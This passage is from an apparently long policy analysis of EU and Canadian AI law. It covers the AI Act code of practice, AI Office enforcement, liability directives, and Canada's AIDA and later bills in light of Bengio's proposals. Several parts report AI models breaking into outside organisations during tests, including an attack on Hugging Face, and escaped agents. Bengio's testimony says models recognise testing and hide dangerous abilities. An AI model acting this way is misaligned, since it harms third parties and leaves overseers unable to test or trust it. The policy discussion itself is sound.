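Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission considers its commitments under the code when setting a fine. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic signed too. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, the chapter relevant to Bengio's proposals.

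Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. His complaint is fair on outside evaluation, since the Act lets developers test their own models. But Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show the European Commission another adequate way of doing so. No leading Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the Commission's list of signatories. Bengio and his co-authors could therefore bind most of the American frontier companies to outside evaluation only because those companies agreed to it.

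### What the Commission can now enforce

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office had to rely on persuasion. It held technical talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". Persuasion can be slow. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

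Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, require safeguards, and impose fines, including for refusing access. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Because the developer would not choose those experts, these evaluations are closer to the audits Bengio wants than anything in the American laws or the White House Accord.

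A few days earlier, on 27 July, the EU had amended the Act through a package called the digital omnibus. The package mainly helped businesses that use AI in sensitive fields such as hiring, by postponing the rules for these "high-risk" systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product (European Commission). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, this delay did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models. The package also gave the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*), so the same officials can examine both a chatbot or agent and the model behind it.

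The first test came with the break-ins of summer 2026, which included OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

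On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, because both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, and Article 55 gives them some support because it includes risks that stem from "the development" of a model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. The Commission could argue its case more easily if the models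 were already on sale, or if it could show that the company was also using them for ordinary work.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out several readings under which it does, and the arguments against them. If the Act does not cover such models, it will have the same gap as the ban on deployment in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

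The AI Office is also small for this work. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, fewer than a third of its staff work on safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Political pressure could also limit enforcement. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs.

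### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

The Commission's fines on developers go to the public budget, so they don't directly compensate victims. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to help victims, would have kept negligence as the basis of a claim but made two parts of the case easier to prove.

The first change would have let a court order the company behind a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant records if a victim had a plausible claim. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had failed in its duty of care.

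The other change was a presumption of causation. Suppose a company fails to test its hiring software for bias, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. She would still have had to prove that the company failed to test the software and that the rejection harmed her. But if that failure had probably influenced the rejection, the court could have presumed that it did, leaving the company to prove otherwise. Without such a rule, she might have to explain how the missing test changed the output of a system that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

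The directive would have set a minimum, so countries could have kept rules more favourable to victims. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thought it made too little allowance for how hard it is to get useful evidence about self-learning systems, especially general-purpose ones. The proposal would have done less for victims of frontier models than its name suggests. The duty to disclose covered only high-risk systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. For other systems, the presumption of causation applied only if a court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link.

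In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission's proposed AI liability directive only called for a review, five years after it took effect, of whether either was necessary. That proposed review is the closest the EU has come to making insurance compulsory in its AI law.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme. Jozef Síkela, a commissioner, later told the Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant and that nobody expected an agreement soon, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, replied that the withdrawal would deny businesses the legal certainty they need to innovate. The complaint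 is reasonable because a company selling AI across the EU still has to follow 27 national versions of negligence law.

### Product liability from December 2026

The EU completed its other liability reform in 2024, when it updated the rules that have let consumers claim for damage from defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale before then generally stay under the old rules, though a substantial later modification can bring them under the new ones.

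The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court can consider whether the product keeps learning after release and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

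Victims still get much of the help with evidence here that the withdrawn directive would have offered. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
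|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault | A defect, whether or not anyone was careless |
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| Harm covered | Whatever national law compensates, which can include discrimination | Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, loss of private data |
| Help with evidence | Disclosure for high-risk systems; presumption of causation | Disclosure; presumptions of defect and causation |

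A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter more for frontier AI than for most products, because existing tests can't reliably rule out dangerous abilities and a developer could argue that the fault was impossible to find. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues tried to prevent a similar excuse by proposing that developers be held responsible for releasing powerful systems whose behaviour they can't predict. EU countries can restrict the defence, so the result may vary between them.

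Under the directive, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy also do not by themselves give anyone a claim. Companies can't claim at all, and individuals can't claim for property or data that they use only for work. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which would probably cover a volunteer who publishes an altered model. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* notes that cases about discrimination, damaged reputations and automated decisions are usually small and hard to prove, but matter most politically.

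The attack on Hugging Face meets almost none of the directive's conditions. The victim was a company, the stolen data belonged to its business, and the attacker was a model under test that was not on the market. If a model on sale shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital would have to rely on national law for its own losses.

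### The argument in October 2026

These gaps revived the debate the Commission had tried to close. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was a lead negotiator for the Parliament on the AI Act, argued that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. He added that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when a system makes its own decisions.

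Socialists and Greens took up the demand in a parliamentary debate on 22 October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that covers testing and development as well as products on sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

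Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead the Parliament's work on the omnibus, opposed new rules. She said the AI Act was already a full rulebook, parts of which had yet to take effect, and worried that Europe's developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Síkela also pointed to the AI Act and the revised product directive. It is fair to wait before rewriting that directive, because nobody yet knows how well it will work. But legislators who wait will learn little about harms the directive clearly excludes, and the AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation.

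The competitiveness argument is also weaker against a law limited to frontier models, because few European companies train them and many could be harmed by an escaped agent. A short act could make frontier developers strictly liable for break-ins by their models, including during tests, and let affected businesses claim damages. It would not apply to most European start-ups, though it might cover Mistral.

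The centre-right is divided on this. Axel Voss, the German conservative who had led the Parliament's work on the directive before the Commission withdrew it, proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would include liability, incident reports and compulsory testing of AI systems before they enter the market. Of the ideas members raised in the debate, his was closest to Bengio's package.

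## Canada

Canada already had a general AI bill before Parliament when Bengio began asking for licences in 2023. Justin Trudeau's government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. Bengio supported AIDA and asked Parliament to strengthen it. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and Canada still has no law on frontier models.

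### Broad duties, with the details left for later

AIDA would mainly have regulated "high-impact" systems. The company responsible for one would have had to identify and reduce risks of harm or biased results, monitor its safeguards, publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister about serious harm. A minister who suspected a breach could have ordered an audit by the company or an independent auditor. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm.

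The bill did not require a licence, and at first it did not define "high-impact". The government would have defined the term later by regulation, and settled most of the practical detail the same way. Bengio praised this design to the US Senate as agile, since officials can usually change a regulation much faster than legislators amend a statute. But a company could not tell from the bill whether the law would cover it. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, later proposed amendments that defined high-impact systems in a schedule and added separate categories for machine learning and general-purpose systems.

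### A registry from the first day

Bengio testified on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 February 2024. He co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI, which had discussed the bill. The committee's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology* records that he broadly supported AIDA but expected it to take about two years to become enforceable. He wanted some provisions to apply as soon as Parliament passed it.

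Bengio suggested starting with a registry. Developers of systems above a set level of capability would report their safety and security measures and their safety assessments to the government. A regulator would use the reports to write requirements for "future permits" to develop and deploy such systems. Hadfield and colleagues had also seen registration as a possible foundation for licensing, but developers would have reported more evidence about safety under Bengio's proposal than under theirs.

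He proposed that the threshold start at 10²⁶ operations, to match President Biden's executive order, and that the regulator be able to adjust it later. The official record has "operations per second", apparently a slip, because the American threshold counted the total operations in a training run. Bengio thought the threshold would separate potentially dangerous systems from the 99.9% that posed no risk to national security. No existing system met California's similar threshold that June, so the Canadian registry would probably have started empty. It could still have been useful, because the duty to register would have been in place before larger models arrived, but it would have given the public little protection at first.

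Bengio also wanted the law to list national security risks and threats to society among the high-impact categories. His examples were systems that could easily help someone design weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate people as well as a person can, or copy themselves against instructions. Finally, he wanted developers to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they finished training it, and again before they deployed it. He had proposed the same two stages to the US Senate forum two months earlier.

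Bengio's opening statement did not mention liability or insurance. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, came closer to Bengio's wider proposals by asking for a system in which an agency could issue fines and courts could still compensate victims. Cofone also criticised AIDA for defining harm only as harm to individuals. If hiring software is biased, for example, a rejected applicant may never know whether they lost the job because of the bias, although the effect on a whole group is visible.

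Rick Perkins, a Conservative from Nova Scotia, thought the new general-purpose category might be too broad. A company in his constituency was training an AI system to tell scallops from surf clams, which he did not consider high-impact. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems needed to be covered because they could be the most dangerous if misused and their harms were the least certain. He expected the extra oversight to encourage developers to build specialised systems instead. A well-drafted general-purpose category would not have covered the shellfish system, because it does only one narrow job.

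### Voluntary codes and criminals

Canada already had a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, which Bengio had signed. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, asked him how the code and the bill fitted together. Bengio said voluntary codes were useful for getting started quickly, but that this one was very vague and nobody could guarantee that companies would follow it. He argued that without compulsory rules, competition forces well-meaning companies "to do as bad as the worst guy in the class".

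Members of other parties had similar doubts, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois suggested that irresponsible companies could benefit from everyone else's self-regulation. Brian Masse of the New Democrats described a voluntary agreement on car repairs that he had accepted in place of a law. He said that only some manufacturers followed it, Tesla had not signed until recently, and the industry was lobbying Parliament about the issue again. This supports Bengio's argument, at least where good conduct is expensive and companies face no penalty for staying out.

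At the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Conservative MP Bernard Généreux asked whether the bill would make Canadians safer from terrorists and scammers, who would ignore it. Bengio thought it would, because it would force legitimate Canadian companies to protect their systems from criminals. He conceded that criminals could still use systems designed elsewhere, and said this was why countries needed treaties.

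That is a large concession for Canada, because most of the leading models are American or Chinese. A duty that applied only to Canadian companies would protect few of the models criminals would probably want. A duty on anyone who offered a frontier model in Canada would cover more of them, but a developer would lose much less by leaving Canada, with about 40 million people, than by leaving the EU, with about 450 million. Garon asked whether Canada was big enough to have any influence. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, answered that Canada was known for its research and would gain credibility by acting at home. That credibility could help in treaty negotiations, but it would not make foreign companies comply.

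### Amend the bill or start again

Bengio urged Parliament to pass AIDA quickly because he thought an imperfect law that officials could adapt later was better than none. Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal member, said other witnesses had told the committee to scrap the bill and start over. Turnbull said some people wanted to split AIDA from the rest of C-27 and redo it.

One complaint was that the bill gave the government too much discretion without clear limits from Parliament. Perkins said it could take Parliament five to ten years to return to a law, and he did not want to give the department "a blank cheque" in the meantime. He wanted the statute to set out a few principles, such as transparency, much as the Canada Health Act sets out principles for medical care. Bengio also favoured a law based on principles, which he thought would let regulators adapt the details to other countries' rules.

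The proposed regulator's weak independence was a serious flaw in AIDA, because the bill left so much to regulation that its effect would depend heavily on who wrote and enforced the rules. Régis supported the bill, but objected that the AI and data commissioner would be closely tied to the industry department, which also funded AI. She wanted a separate office that could impose penalties, order companies to correct problems and hear complaints from the public. Brad Vis, a Conservative, doubted that the department was competent to regulate AI at all when the government still struggled to pay its own employees.

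Critics also disliked how the government had prepared Bill C-27. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in March 2026 that AI policy had suffered from a lack of genuine, widespread consultation, though he still wanted a comprehensive AI law. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said at the same meeting that the bill had always felt rushed and had largely mirrored the EU's approach. He said reviving it under a new name would repeat the mistake and could make Canadian AI less competitive (*Evidence Number 029*, 2026).

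Events have partly supported Bengio. Nearly three years after his testimony, Parliament has passed neither AIDA nor the better bill that some people wanted. But by his estimate, if Parliament had passed AIDA in mid-2024, officials could not have enforced most of it until about mid-2026, shortly before the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins came to light. Only the provisions he wanted to add, such as the registry, would have applied sooner. Parliament could have passed a short law creating only the registry, and most of the objections to AIDA would not have applied to it.

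### A new minister and a different emphasis

C-27 was still in committee when Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025 and announced that he would resign. The prorogation ended the parliamentary session, and C-27 died along with every other government bill that had not passed.

Mark Carney, the next prime minister, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech, in June 2025, Solomon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on economic benefits. His regulatory priorities would be privacy and data protection (Global News, 2025). He later described his aim as a "middle path" between the EU's strict rules and the hands-off American approach, according to the accountants' body CPA Ontario.

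Solomon has also said that he will not bring back the old AI law, according to the business news site The Logic. At the same event, the Attention Forum, Bengio asked for independent auditors or insurers to assess developers. He blamed lobbying by technology companies for the political turn against regulation, and cited Leading the Future, an American political fund with more than US$100 million from Silicon Valley donors. The fund is good evidence of the industry's influence in the United States, but it does little to explain why the Canadian government changed course.

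Solomon's department then held a 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy, which attracted about 10,000 responses. Ron Deibert, director of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, refused to take part because he did not want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes" (Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026)). Geist gave the government credit for publishing the raw responses, but thought its summaries, prepared with AI, misrepresented what experts and the public cared about most. The previous government had drawn much the same complaint about consultation.

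### Bengio's narrower request in March 2026

Bengio testified to Parliament twice more in March 2026. On 12 March he told a Senate committee that the most advanced models now appeared to recognise when they were being tested and might hide dangerous abilities, so companies' methods for reducing the danger were unreliable. He asked for national laws, international treaties and more transparency from companies. He also warned that another country could suddenly cut off Canada's access to powerful AI, and recommended building safe frontier systems with like-minded countries (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026)). The American order that led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models shows how quickly access can be lost.

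Eleven days later, Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc member of the Commons committee, asked him what kind of law Canada needed. In an answer he called "very simple", Bengio said companies should be open about how they manage risk, and that this process should show their systems "will not create harms that scientists can anticipate". He said the laws in California, New York and the EU followed the same template. He did not mention licences, the registry or insurance in this answer.

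The transparency Bengio asked for resembles those laws, but his request that developers demonstrate safety is much stricter. California's SB 53 lets a developer write its own safety framework, and New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Scientists can already anticipate that a capable model might help with a cyberattack. If a developer had to show that its model would not do so, its burden of proof would be much the same as under Bengio's licensing proposal, although he did not say who would judge the evidence. By September he was calling for licences again, this time at the UN Security Council, so his milder request to the Commons committee probably reflected what he thought Canada might accept.

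He also denied that regulation explains why Europe lags behind in AI. He blamed a lack of confidence and cautious investors in both Europe and Canada, and said that all but one of the American companies had agreed to the EU's code of practice, though xAI had signed only part of it. Geist preferred a narrower transparency act that would make companies publish their policies and disclose which works they used in training. After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Solomon had met OpenAI's executives to learn the company's policies on banning users and reporting them to the police. Geist thought people should be able to learn such policies without a meeting.

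### Chatbot rules at home, a board abroad

In June 2026 the government published a strategy called "AI for all", according to the Technology and Security Podcast's *Velocity Shock* (2026). It also introduced a privacy bill and proposed to keep children under 16 off social media, Karadeglija reports in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

The measure closest to AI safety is Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", with measures against harmful content and procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British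 Columbia, wanted the government to go further and address chatbots' tendency to flatter users (Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026)).

These duties concern how chatbots treat their users. They might help in a case like Tumbler Ridge, but they do not replace registering frontier models, auditing their developers or making developers pay for a catastrophe. They would not cover a model that escaped from a test, for example, because it would not have been talking to a customer. Geist had warned in March against adding chatbots to online harms legislation. The earlier bill had exempted private messages and did not require companies to monitor them, and he thought extending it to chatbots would gut those protections.

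Solomon has been more ambitious internationally. After the summer's break-ins, he proposed the "technology stability board" to regulate AI, as Riehl reported. In September he discussed an international safety organisation with his counterparts in the G7 group of large democracies (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*), and Carney discussed the proposed board with other leaders.

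When asked the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon pointed to its domestic legislation, including the chatbot rules, and to the $150 million it was investing in Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). Canada is a major funder of Bengio's research but has not adopted his main proposals for regulation.

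On 3 December Solomon said that countries urgently needed to set up the board, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. This is a marked change from his first speech, 18 months earlier. An international board makes sense for Canada because a Canadian licence alone would bind hardly any frontier developers, few of which are based there. But the board could stop a release only if member countries gave its decisions legal force at home. Canada has no statute that requires a developer to register a frontier model or lets an official refuse its release, so Parliament would have to pass one before Canada could enforce the board's decisions.
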